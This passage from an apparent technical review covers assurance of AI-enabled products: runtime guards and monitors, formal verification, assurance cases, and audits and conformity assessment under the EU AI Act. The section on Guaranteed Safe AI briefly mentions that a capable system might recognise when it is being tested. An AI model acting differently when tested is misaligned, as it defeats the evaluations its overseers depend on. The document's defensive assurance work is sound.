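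The guard depends on the same measured concentration and the same model of the body, so it does not close those gaps. A proof about the network can still help by showing that the guard will never have to step in. That matters little when the guard would only reduce a dose of antibiotic slightly, but a great deal when it would brake fully on a motorway or when an attacker could trigger it on purpose.

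In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, verified one when the complex controller is about to do something unsafe. The monitor has to switch early enough for the simpler controller to keep the system safe. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that verifies a barrier function while the system runs, but only for the states the system could reach in the next few moments. This can greatly reduce the computation needed. If a system has six state variables and each needs ten grid points, checking every state takes a million points, while checking a single path takes about ten.

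This saves work, but the monitor must finish each check before the next one is due. If a car needs three seconds to stop and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second, each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within a tenth of a second. Henzinger and colleagues tried the method on a simulated satellite approaching another and found that it added little computation. A warning to the operator means that the proof may no longer hold, so the product still needs a safe fallback.

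Guards are weakest where the product has to perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car must locate other vehicles, and usually needs machine learning to do so. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and methods, several layers of guards, and very narrow operating conditions for each. *Science of Safe AI* identifies the same weakness, since a monitor in use has no correct answer to check against. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such products need both views.

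For control functions with a simple and nearly harmless safe action, it seems better to start by verifying the guard. For other control functions, proving properties of the network is worth the extra effort. For perception, neither approach yet gives a guarantee about the real world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme proposed in 2024, would extend this kind of proof to much more capable systems. It has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI satisfies the specification in that model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not. Its supporters argue that tests cannot rule out rare catastrophes, especially if a capable system can recognise when it is being tested.

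Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. They argue that avoiding faults altogether requires an understanding of the system and its context that nobody has for current AI. The world model can also be wrong. Vancomycert has all three parts on a small scale, and even its model treats the body as a single container and gets the route of the drug wrong. A model of how an AI system's advice affects a hospital, let alone a society, could be wrong in far more ways, and the proof would not reveal the errors.

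Supporters can reply that the proof could cover a plan the capable system proposes, or a guard that blocks unsafe actions, rather than the system's internal workings. This version is more plausible, and it brings the programme close to the dependability view. The published results reviewed here support it for dosing, collision avoidance and other control problems with a few measurable variables, or with helpful structure such as monotonicity, but not yet for general-purpose AI, where the world model and the specification are both missing.

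### When AI writes the proofs

During 2026, AI systems began to write very large machine-checked proofs, most visibly in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, a small program checks every step, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Sirman and colleagues expected the time needed to derive and prove properties like theirs to limit industrial interest. AI can now do the work that takes much of that time, which removes a practical obstacle to formal verification.

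AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the coding tool Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 main questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Several established research tools did worse on both counts. But because Vibecheck is a verifier and not a proof, its users have to trust its code in a way that users of a machine-checked proof do not.

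Similar tools are becoming available for ordinary software, which makes up most of an AI-based product. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes add-ons that let AI coding agents choose and run more than 60 existing software verifiers without expert help. *VCG*, Emergence AI's account of its own system, describes AI agents that turn a plain-English request into a working Python program. The system supplies machine-checked certificates for the parts it can verify and labels the rest as unverified. It also rejects vacuous proofs, which succeed only because the property places no constraint on the program. For example, "the dose is zero whenever the reading is both below 70 and above 100" is true of every pump, because no reading can be both.

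Even when proofs become easier to produce, the computation needed for splitting still limits what a verifier can settle about a large network, and choosing the right property remains almost as hard. A famous conjecture in mathematics is usually short, and experts have agreed on its wording for decades. A pump's specification is new, depends on the patients and the hospital, and may contain a mistake that nobody notices because the proof succeeds. When the same AI turns a plain-English request into a specification and then proves that the system meets it, a misunderstanding of the request can pass through both steps.

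Engineers could use some of the saved labour to check the specification itself. Before proving anything about the network, they could ask an AI to prove simple consequences of the specification that a doctor would expect, such as that the total includes any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. In Vancomycert, the failure of that proof would have exposed the missing term.

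## Joining the evidence in an assurance case and a single process

The maker of an insulin pump may have a list of hazards, a set of threat ratings, a test report and a proof, but none of these alone shows that the pump is safe enough to sell. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the whole product in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case or a security case, depending on the claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists ISO 26262 for cars and UL 4600 for autonomous products among the standards that promote assurance cases, and some regulators use them in certification.

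### A small assurance case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the product. Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim.

Suppose the pump must not deliver insulin while the wearer's blood sugar is below 70. Engineers have added a guard that sets the dose to zero whenever the sensor reading is below 80. The 10-point margin allows for sensor error. The top claim is that when adults use the pump at home, it delivers at most one dose in 10,000 while their blood sugar is below 70. Four smaller claims support it.

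| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analysts have found the ways this could happen | Hazard analysis and threat model | They overlooked a cause, such as a wearer who calibrates the sensor wrongly |
| 2. The pump gives no insulin when the reading is below 80 | Formal proof about the guard | The program on the pump differs from the one in the proof |
| 3. The reading is at most ten units above the true value | The sensor maker's guarantee from the second day of use, and test results for the first day | The people in the tests were unlike the wearers |
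| 4. The pump rejects forged readings | Attempted break-ins, using the attacks in the threat model | An attacker steals the key that marks readings as genuine |

Together, the last three claims imply that the guard blocks the dose whenever the true value is below 70, because a genuine reading is at most ten units too high and therefore below 80. The hazard analysis and the threat model identify which claims the case needs, but they don't show that anything is safe. Without the threat model, the case might have omitted the fourth claim and still looked complete.

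Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six main elements. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller ones, and solutions are evidence. The other three are context, assumptions and justifications. In the pump's tree, "adults using the pump at home" is context.

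The entries in the last column are defeaters, reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence might fail. One defeater for the third claim, found in the pump's hazard analysis, is that the phone may resend an old, high reading after losing its connection. Under *Assurance 2.0*, a method described below, engineers can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the product or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. Here they could make the pump reject readings more than ten minutes old.

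*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example where the answer is less clear. A safety case about the misuse of AI for hacking includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. Someone has raised a defeater against the evidence, and the published case leaves open whether the developer will fix the problem or accept it. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the top claim fails.

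### Combining a proof with tests

A proof that holds under an assumption A rules out failures while A is true. The remaining risk is

P(failure) = P(A is false) × P(failure when A is false).

In the pump, A is the third claim, that the reading is at most ten units too high. Suppose a sensor lasts ten days and its maker guarantees this limit from the second day, so about a tenth of all doses fall outside the guarantee. To support the top claim with 95% confidence by testing doses from all ten days, the tester would need about 30,000 doses without a failure. With the proof, the tester needs only 2,995, all from the first day, about a tenth as many. These doses show a failure rate below one in 1,000 on the first day, which is below one in 10,000 overall because only a tenth of doses fall on that day.

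The saving depends on the guarantee. Suppose one later reading in 1,000 breaks it and, in the worst case, each such reading leads to a wrong dose. This adds 0.9 × 0.001, or nine failures in 10,000 doses, bringing the total to one in 1,000, ten times the limit in the top claim. Further tests of the guard would not reveal this, so the next tests should compare later readings with laboratory blood tests. But showing that the guarantee fails less than once in 10,000 readings would take about 30,000 comparisons. The pump's maker saves effort only if the sensor's maker has already done this work, perhaps for many products at once.

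*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates this kind of reasoning. The main example is a car that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three. The radar's accuracy is guaranteed when the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. Vin and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that if both are accurate, the median is accurate too, whatever distance the camera reports.

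The proof covered 35% of the simulated cases, so the tool used its eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. The lower bound on the probability that the car keeps a safe distance rose from 91.55% to 94.59%. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall, the proof covered 53% of cases and the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. In both, the upper bound on the probability of failure shrank roughly in proportion to the share of cases that still needed testing, as the formula predicts.

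These bounds apply to the simulator and assume that the sensor guarantees never fail. The simulated camera returned the true distance plus a little random noise, so the study did not test a real vision network. The example therefore shows more about limiting a product's dependence on a learned component than about assessing that component. Writing the proofs may now be the easier part. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the similarly complex drone example in a few minutes.

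An attacker can change the calculation by blinding the laser in clear weather, which breaks the assumption within the 35% of cases that nobody simulated. The assurance case therefore needs a separate claim about attacks on the sensors, like the fourth claim for the pump.

When several claims must all be true, ScenicProver adds up their probabilities of failure. If one claim holds with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes work as expected in 99% of cases, which lowers the final figure by one percentage point. This bound is valid even when the failures are related, but it becomes weak in a long argument. For fifty claims that each hold with probability 99%, it guarantees only a 50% probability that all of them hold.

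Testers can also use results from proofs. When a proof fails, a programmer often cannot tell whether the program is wrong or the proof needs more detail. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) describes Proof2Test, a tool that turns the counterexample from a failed proof into a test that the programmer can run step by step.

### When two pieces of evidence count for less than two

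*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes complementary evidence, where each item covers a different part of a claim, from alternative evidence, where each item supports the whole claim. A proof and a set of tests can be alternatives, so if one turns out to be worthless, the other still provides some confidence. Having both adds less confidence if they can be wrong for the same reason.

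Suppose a proof and a test each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous pump. If their errors are independent, both pass it only 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, an error in the specification. Both then pass the dangerous pump about 5.3% of the time, so the second piece of evidence adds much less than it would if the errors were independent.

The vancomycin controller from the previous section shows how this could happen. Its specification omitted the drug already in the patient's blood. A tester who calculated the permitted dose from the same formula would have repeated the omission, and the test result would have matched the proof. A doctor who measured the total concentration in simulated patients would probably have noticed the error. Shared data cause the same problem. If the training records, the test records and the limits of a runtime monitor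 all come from adults at one hospital, agreement among them provides little evidence about children.

Software can also pass a long run of tests for reasons other than reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists three: the inputs were easy, the test generator never produces the inputs that cause failures, or the check on the results misses failures. More tests of the same kind would not expose any of these problems. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the protection system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming tests are independent can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

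Researchers disagree about how to quantify this. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adds up confidence from independent evidence and averages it for dependent evidence. With averaging, a second item of equal strength adds nothing, which understates confidence when the evidence overlaps only partly, as in the example of the two 10% errors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, vary the calculation with the degree of dependence and diversity among the claims. This seems more realistic, though someone still has to judge how much two pieces of evidence overlap.

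The judgement also affects how far earlier evidence can shorten testing. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if there is 95% confidence that a system has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A system that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year would then need 10,000 hours of testing before release, and safe operation in that year would support confidence in the next. If the 95% rests on two pieces of evidence that share an error, the shorter test is not justified.

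### Methods made for machine learning

Traditional safety cases start from a precise specification, which learned components often lack. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also change the underlying model in ways the product maker can't control.

Their templates allow other kinds of argument, such as comparing the AI with the system or people it would replace. This may be the best argument available, but being "no worse than current practice" is reassuring only if someone has measured current practice. Lee and colleagues note that current practice may never have been formally certified.

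With AMLAS, the method that the SMIRK team followed, a team builds the argument while it develops the learned component. The team first works out what the safety of the whole system requires of the component. Then, at each of the requirements, data, training, verification and deployment stages, it fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own evidence. At the data stage, for example, it must show why the data suit the safety requirements. AMLAS makes gaps visible, but it does not specify what error rate is acceptable.

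*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error, and explains that AMLAS arguments are meaningful only as part of an argument about the whole system and its context. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and having little tool support. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists further methods, including the BIG Argument and PRAISE, which starts from ethical principles. The same paper considers existing approaches hard to apply to newer driving models that take both camera images and written instructions.

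The Assurance 2.0 method concentrates on the quality of the reasoning. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), proposes that each step be deductively valid wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. For example, "The pump passed 2,995 tests, so it rarely fails" needs a side claim to be valid, namely that the tests represent normal use, which the engineer must also support. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the method's other parts, including reusable pieces of argument called theories.

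A team can combine the two methods, using AMLAS to identify what evidence to collect about a learned component and *Assurance 2.0* to check strictly whether that evidence supports the claim.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) reports her view that developers should instead try to show when the system becomes unsafe. Her objection is serious because the company that wants to sell the product usually writes the assurance case.

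In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that the people who judge a case are fallible and prone to this bias. Their method therefore requires a systematic search for defeaters. The Assurance 2.0 manifesto also proposes "countercases", which argue against the top claim.

Another safeguard is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a safe pump passes a certain test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 90% of the time. A pass would raise an engineer's confidence that the pump is safe from 50% to only 52%. A test that dangerous pumps usually fail would be much more useful.

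It is hard to measure how thoroughly engineers have searched for defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on the share of known defeaters that engineers have resolved. A case with 9 out of 10 resolved scores better than one with 15 out of 20, but the engineers on the second case may have searched harder. The score also gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one.

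Evidence that assurance cases find faults is limited. In *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015), a small case study of a software service, the developer wrote an assurance case and the future operator challenged it. The operator raised nine objections before the service started, including that a storage disk could fail. There was no time to redesign the storage, so the operator agreed to deal with a failure during operation.

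The study had no comparison group, so an ordinary design review might have found the same problems. But it suggests that the critic should be someone the product will affect. None of the works discussed here tests whether products with assurance cases have fewer accidents than similar products without them. The strongest reason to write an assurance case is that it exposes assumptions for others to challenge, which helps only if someone challenges them.

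### Generating arguments automatically

Engineers have to update an assurance case whenever its evidence changes, so several groups have automated part of the work. Yan and colleagues start with requirements written in a restricted form of English. Templates turn each requirement into a formal statement, a suitable checker tests it against a model of the software, and the result goes back into the case as evidence. They tried this on four systems, including a robot that removes screws and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. Someone has to rewrite a changed requirement by hand, but the rest can run automatically.

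Language models can also draft the argument. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses AI agents to write cases for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that automatic generation creates problems of trust, traceability and bias. *LLMs as Judges* explores using language models as reviewers. If the same model writes and reviews a case, the review shares the draft's errors and so counts for less than an independent one. It would be safer to have a different model search for defeaters and let a person decide which ones matter.

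### Three designs for a single process

An assurance case connects results but does not specify who should produce them or when. Three recent designs are intended to organise that work. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* for the US Department of Defense. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Continuous Assurance Framework for autonomous robots. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao's paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, gives rules for combining the properties of components.

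| Design | Order | What feeds back | What it leaves out | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues | Claims and a plan, then repeated assessment and improvement, then monitoring | Assessments change the system, and incidents can reopen earlier phases | Specific methods and acceptance criteria | No reported trial |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | Formal models and checks, then monitoring, then new checks after changes | New results update the argument, and alarms would reopen claims | Threat analysis and, for now, learned components | A model of a nuclear inspection robot, design phase only |
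| Zhao | Measured properties of each component, then rules that combine them, then a release decision | Errors in use trigger an alert or a return to an earlier version | Hazard analysis and threat modelling | One illustrative chatbot |

The defence framework has three phases, "prepare", "establish" and "maintain". In the first, developers describe the system, write the claims and decide what evidence each claim will need before the main assessments begin. This order makes it harder to choose claims to fit the evidence they later find. The framework also gathers safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one case. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot that security testers and a safety board both approve, although an altered image could make it move dangerously.

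In the second phase, developers repeatedly assess and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case. Each programme sets its own criteria under the framework, so two programmes could accept very different risks.

Abeywickrama and colleagues automate more but cover less. Their robot patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops when it becomes critical. They check its logic with the modelling language RoboChart and use the tool PRISM to calculate probabilities, such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed PRISM property, a plugin reruns the check and rewrites the part of the argument that depends on it, but engineers still link the RoboChart results by hand. The monitoring and change phases exist only as a design.

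Automatic updating does not check whether a formula matches its description. One PRISM property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode. The published formula requires only that, at some point, the radiation is at warning level while the robot is in that mode. A robot that ignored one warning and responded to the next could satisfy this formula. The plugin would still add a successful result to the argument as evidence, so someone needs to compare each formula with the claim it supports.

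Zhao attaches a record to each dataset or model, giving a measured property, its value, the evidence and the conditions. Rules are then used to calculate the properties of the combined system. In the chatbot example, a developer merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the calculated accuracy is 92%. Under another rule, a performance score counts only if training finished properly. After release, an error rate of 3% or more triggers an alert, and one above 4% returns the system to its previous version.

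The arithmetic is correct for the documents, but it may not describe the answers users get. If half the questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the relevant documents is 87.5%. Zhao's other example combines two models that resist 80% and 60% of attacks, and gives the pair the lower value, 60%, as a "conservative" estimate. If the pair resists an attack only when both models do, the worst case is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1, or 40%. Zhao acknowledges that the framework works best with evidence that is certain and measurable, and proposes confidence intervals and signed expert reviews for other cases.

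The defence framework has the best order of the three because it starts with the claims and can include any of the activities. The other two show how to keep parts of the case up to date. Only the defence framework allows for threats from the start, though developers choose how to analyse them. Shukla and colleagues' framework, by contrast, includes threat modelling, security testing and audits but gives little attention to physical hazards that arise without an attacker. A maker who adopts any of these designs should therefore require a joint hazard and threat analysis as an input to the first set of claims.

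## What auditors check and what a certificate attests

The maker of the insulin pump wrote its own assurance case, so a hospital or regulator will want someone else to check it. An auditor can examine either the pump or the company that makes it. Any resulting certificate covers only what the audit criteria cover, and the criteria for a company are very different from those for a pump.

### Auditing the company or examining the product

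ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as procedures for data quality. The company chooses the controls it needs and must justify leaving out the others. An outside auditor reads records and interviews staff to see whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

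At the pump company, the auditor might ask for the procedure for approving training data, pick three datasets and check that someone approved each one. This can show that staff follow the procedure. But the auditor does not have to run the dosing network, and the standard sets no limit on wrong doses, so two companies with the same certificate could accept very different error rates.

Process audits have missed dangerous medical products. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality management system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 without examining the implants. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical-device law now requires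 an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

TÜV Austria, a separate certifier, examines the product itself in its TRUSTED AI scheme. Its white paper *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025) describes criteria for secure software development, the performance of the learned component, ethics and data privacy. The maker must statistically define the product's domain (the inputs it will meet in use) and set a minimum performance based on the risk. Testers then measure performance on data sampled independently from that domain. According to the white paper, auditors commonly find that test data leaked into the training data or that the maker defined the domain badly.

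For the pump, testers could run it on a sample of blood sugar histories from adults who would wear it at home and count the wrong doses. This gives direct evidence about the pump, but no testing can demonstrate very low failure rates or rule out attacks. It also does not show whether the company will prepare its next version with the same care, which a management audit examines.

### A prototype that examines both

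Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a procedure for outside assessors that covers the company's process and the resulting system. They set five requirements for it:

- It should examine both process and outcomes.
- It should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved.
- It should give assessors clear instructions.
- It should lead to concrete recommendations.
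- It should come with evidence that it is usable and effective.

The last requirement is unusual. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no such evidence.

The assessor first identifies the people who lead, design, develop, deploy and use the system, and those it affects. A table of responsibilities shows which stages to ask each person about, and a script supplies the questions. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a scoring table to grade the process and the outcome separately for each topic, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which is for inadequate access, so a company cannot earn a better grade by withholding what the assessor needs.

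The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a system that had labelled business documents but was no longer in use. They also interviewed seven people about a system, still in testing, that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Six experts commented on the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. The researchers concluded that it was sound and comprehensive, worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system, but they also found that it needs to be more flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

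Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is early evidence. They ran both trials themselves and used the first to design the scoring table, so only the housing trial tested something close to the finished procedure. The procedure calls for interviews with people affected by the system, such as housing applicants, but neither trial included these interviews. Kim and colleagues think a proper test of effectiveness would need a long-term randomised study.

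The scoring would also need changes before anyone used it on the pump. It weights all topics equally, so the system's fit with existing business processes, for example, counts as much as testing. A safety engineer would want a single dangerous fault to be enough to refuse a certificate.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

EU law combines the two kinds of audit for some products. The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The pump's maker would go through five steps.

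1. **Classify the system.** An AI system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain laws listed in Annex I. After the amendment, a feature that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. The pump's dosing network clearly qualifies, and EU medical-device law puts pumps that adjust their own dose in its strictest class.

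2. **Write the technical file.** This set of documents has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. It describes the design, the data, the risk management, the tests and the security measures.

3. **Apply harmonised standards where they exist.** A maker who follows a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it does not.

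4. **Have the system assessed.** For the pump, this is the job of a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. It audits the company's quality management system and examines the pump's technical file. For other systems, the maker may do the assessment itself.

5. **Sign a declaration of conformity.** The maker takes responsibility for the product and puts the CE mark on it. The notified body's certificate supports this declaration but does not replace it.

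The table shows who assesses different products. The assessment routes come from the European Commission's *Article 43*, read together with the 2026 amendment.

| Product | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Remote biometric identification | A notified body, or the maker if harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the maker has applied them | 2 December 2027 |
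| Sorting job applications, credit scoring, safety components of a water or power supply | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Insulin pumps and other medical devices | Whoever assesses the device under medical-device law, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Whoever assesses it under machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | The authorities for those sectors | Through sector rules, which must take the AI requirements into account |

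Self-assessment is therefore the normal route for most uses in Annex III, including some that could kill people. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the maker's three steps: verifying that its quality management system complies with the law, examining its own technical file, and verifying that its development of the system matches that file. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these uses, but must consider whether there are enough such bodies.

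**The standards for the AI Act are late.** According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the first standard for the Act in July. EN 18286 covers quality management and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

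An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the same presumption. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found the older standard not fully aligned with the Act. Slides from BSI (2026) list specific gaps. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover the reporting of serious incidents, and it lets a company choose among data controls that the Act makes compulsory.

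The rest of the suite is meant to cover areas such as risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In October 2025, the standards bodies set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) gives reasons AI is hard to standardise, including its random behaviour and dependence on data.

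EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity for a company's management, not for the accuracy or security of its product. A biometrics company therefore cannot self-assess on the basis of EN 18286 alone, because self-assessment requires standards that cover the product requirements. Until the Official Journal cites those standards, the company needs a notified body.

The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products such as the pump a year later. Under the new dates, if the maker lawfully sells one pump of a given model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical pumps without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. Medical-device law still applies to those pumps.

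### What the Act asks for and what it leaves out

The AI Act calls for most of the six activities, though it does not always use their names.

| Activity | What the Act requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A continuing process that covers intended use and foreseeable misuse |
| Threat analysis | Protection against attacks such as data poisoning and inputs crafted to cause errors, which in practice requires an analysis of threats |
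| Testing | Tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the maker sets in advance |
| Formal verification | Nothing |
| Audit | A quality management system, which a notified body audits periodically on the routes that involve one |
| Certification | Required only where the route involves a notified body |

The maker can include a proof in the technical file, for example to show that the pump's guard blocks insulin at low readings, but good test results would also satisfy the Act. It is reasonable for a general law not to require formal proof, since nobody can write a provable specification for choosing the best job applicant. The omission is harder to justify for a simple guard on a medical device, where a proof is feasible and much stronger than a test. A standard for a particular kind of device could require one.

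A larger gap is that the Act requires the maker to choose appropriate thresholds but gives no numbers, so a notified body has to judge whether one wrong dose in 10,000 is acceptable. Without a detailed standard, two notified bodies could reach different answers about the same pump.

### How the rules for road vehicles differ

In countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 has applied this approach to automated lane keeping systems since January 2021. These systems drive the car on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and now up to 130 km/h.

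For the approval, the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety and reviews its hazard analysis and its reasons for considering the design safe. Testers then drive the car in difficult situations, such as when another vehicle cuts in. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report critical incidents. UN Regulation No. 155 also requires a certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management and a risk assessment for the vehicle type.

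Draft general UN rules for automated driving make this structure more explicit. They require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system, a safety case, tests to check the safety case, and reports from vehicles in use. The AI Act has parallels to all of these except the safety case. The pump's technical file must contain the evidence, but nobody has to write an argument for why it is sufficient. The vehicle rules therefore let an assessor challenge the manufacturer's reasoning as well as examine its documents.

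Certification also has to depend more on the safety case than on the tests. A few dozen successful runs cannot demonstrate a low death rate, so they mainly show that the manufacturer's description is accurate. Reports from vehicles in use can later show whether the safety case was right, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

The UN working party on automated vehicles completed the draft of the general rules in January 2026 for a vote by its parent forum in June. Governments have six months to object to a new UN regulation, and Regulation No. 157 took seven months from adoption to entry into force. On that timetable, the general rules would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. In December 2026, manufacturers who want UN approval for automated driving therefore still depend on Regulation No. 157, which covers a narrower range of roads.

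### Who pays the auditor and who checks the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

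The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the safety of a learned component. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the same kind of auditor can report very differently under different incentives.

EU law makes only some of these changes. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, which governs assessment by a notified body, the maker may generally choose any notified body. It must declare that it has not made the same application to another, which prevents simultaneous applications but does not stop the maker from looking for the most lenient body. For some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment. It delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the job if the work is inadequate. The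 company therefore does not choose its assessor, but still pays it directly.

Someone also has to check that auditors are competent. Accreditation is a formal assessment of the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. For notified bodies, a national authority checks competence. The 2026 amendment introduces codes for the products and AI technologies that each body is competent to assess. A body that knows medical devices but has never examined a neural network therefore could not obtain the designation for the pump based on its medical knowledge alone.

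As a temporary exception, notified bodies already designated under medical-device law can assess high-risk AI systems if authorities have checked them against certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The exception avoids a shortage of assessors but lets some start before anyone has fully examined their competence in AI.

### What an auditor can see

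Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, notified bodies examine the technical file and, where relevant, get full access to the training, validation and test data. They can ask the maker for more evidence or tests, and must run their own tests if the maker's do not satisfy them. They get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

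For the pump, this order mostly makes sense, because a notified body can learn a lot by running the dosing network on readings it chooses. But some checks, such as formal verification, need the parameters from the start. A notified body that tests without the parameters may also underestimate what an attacker with a copy of the network could do.

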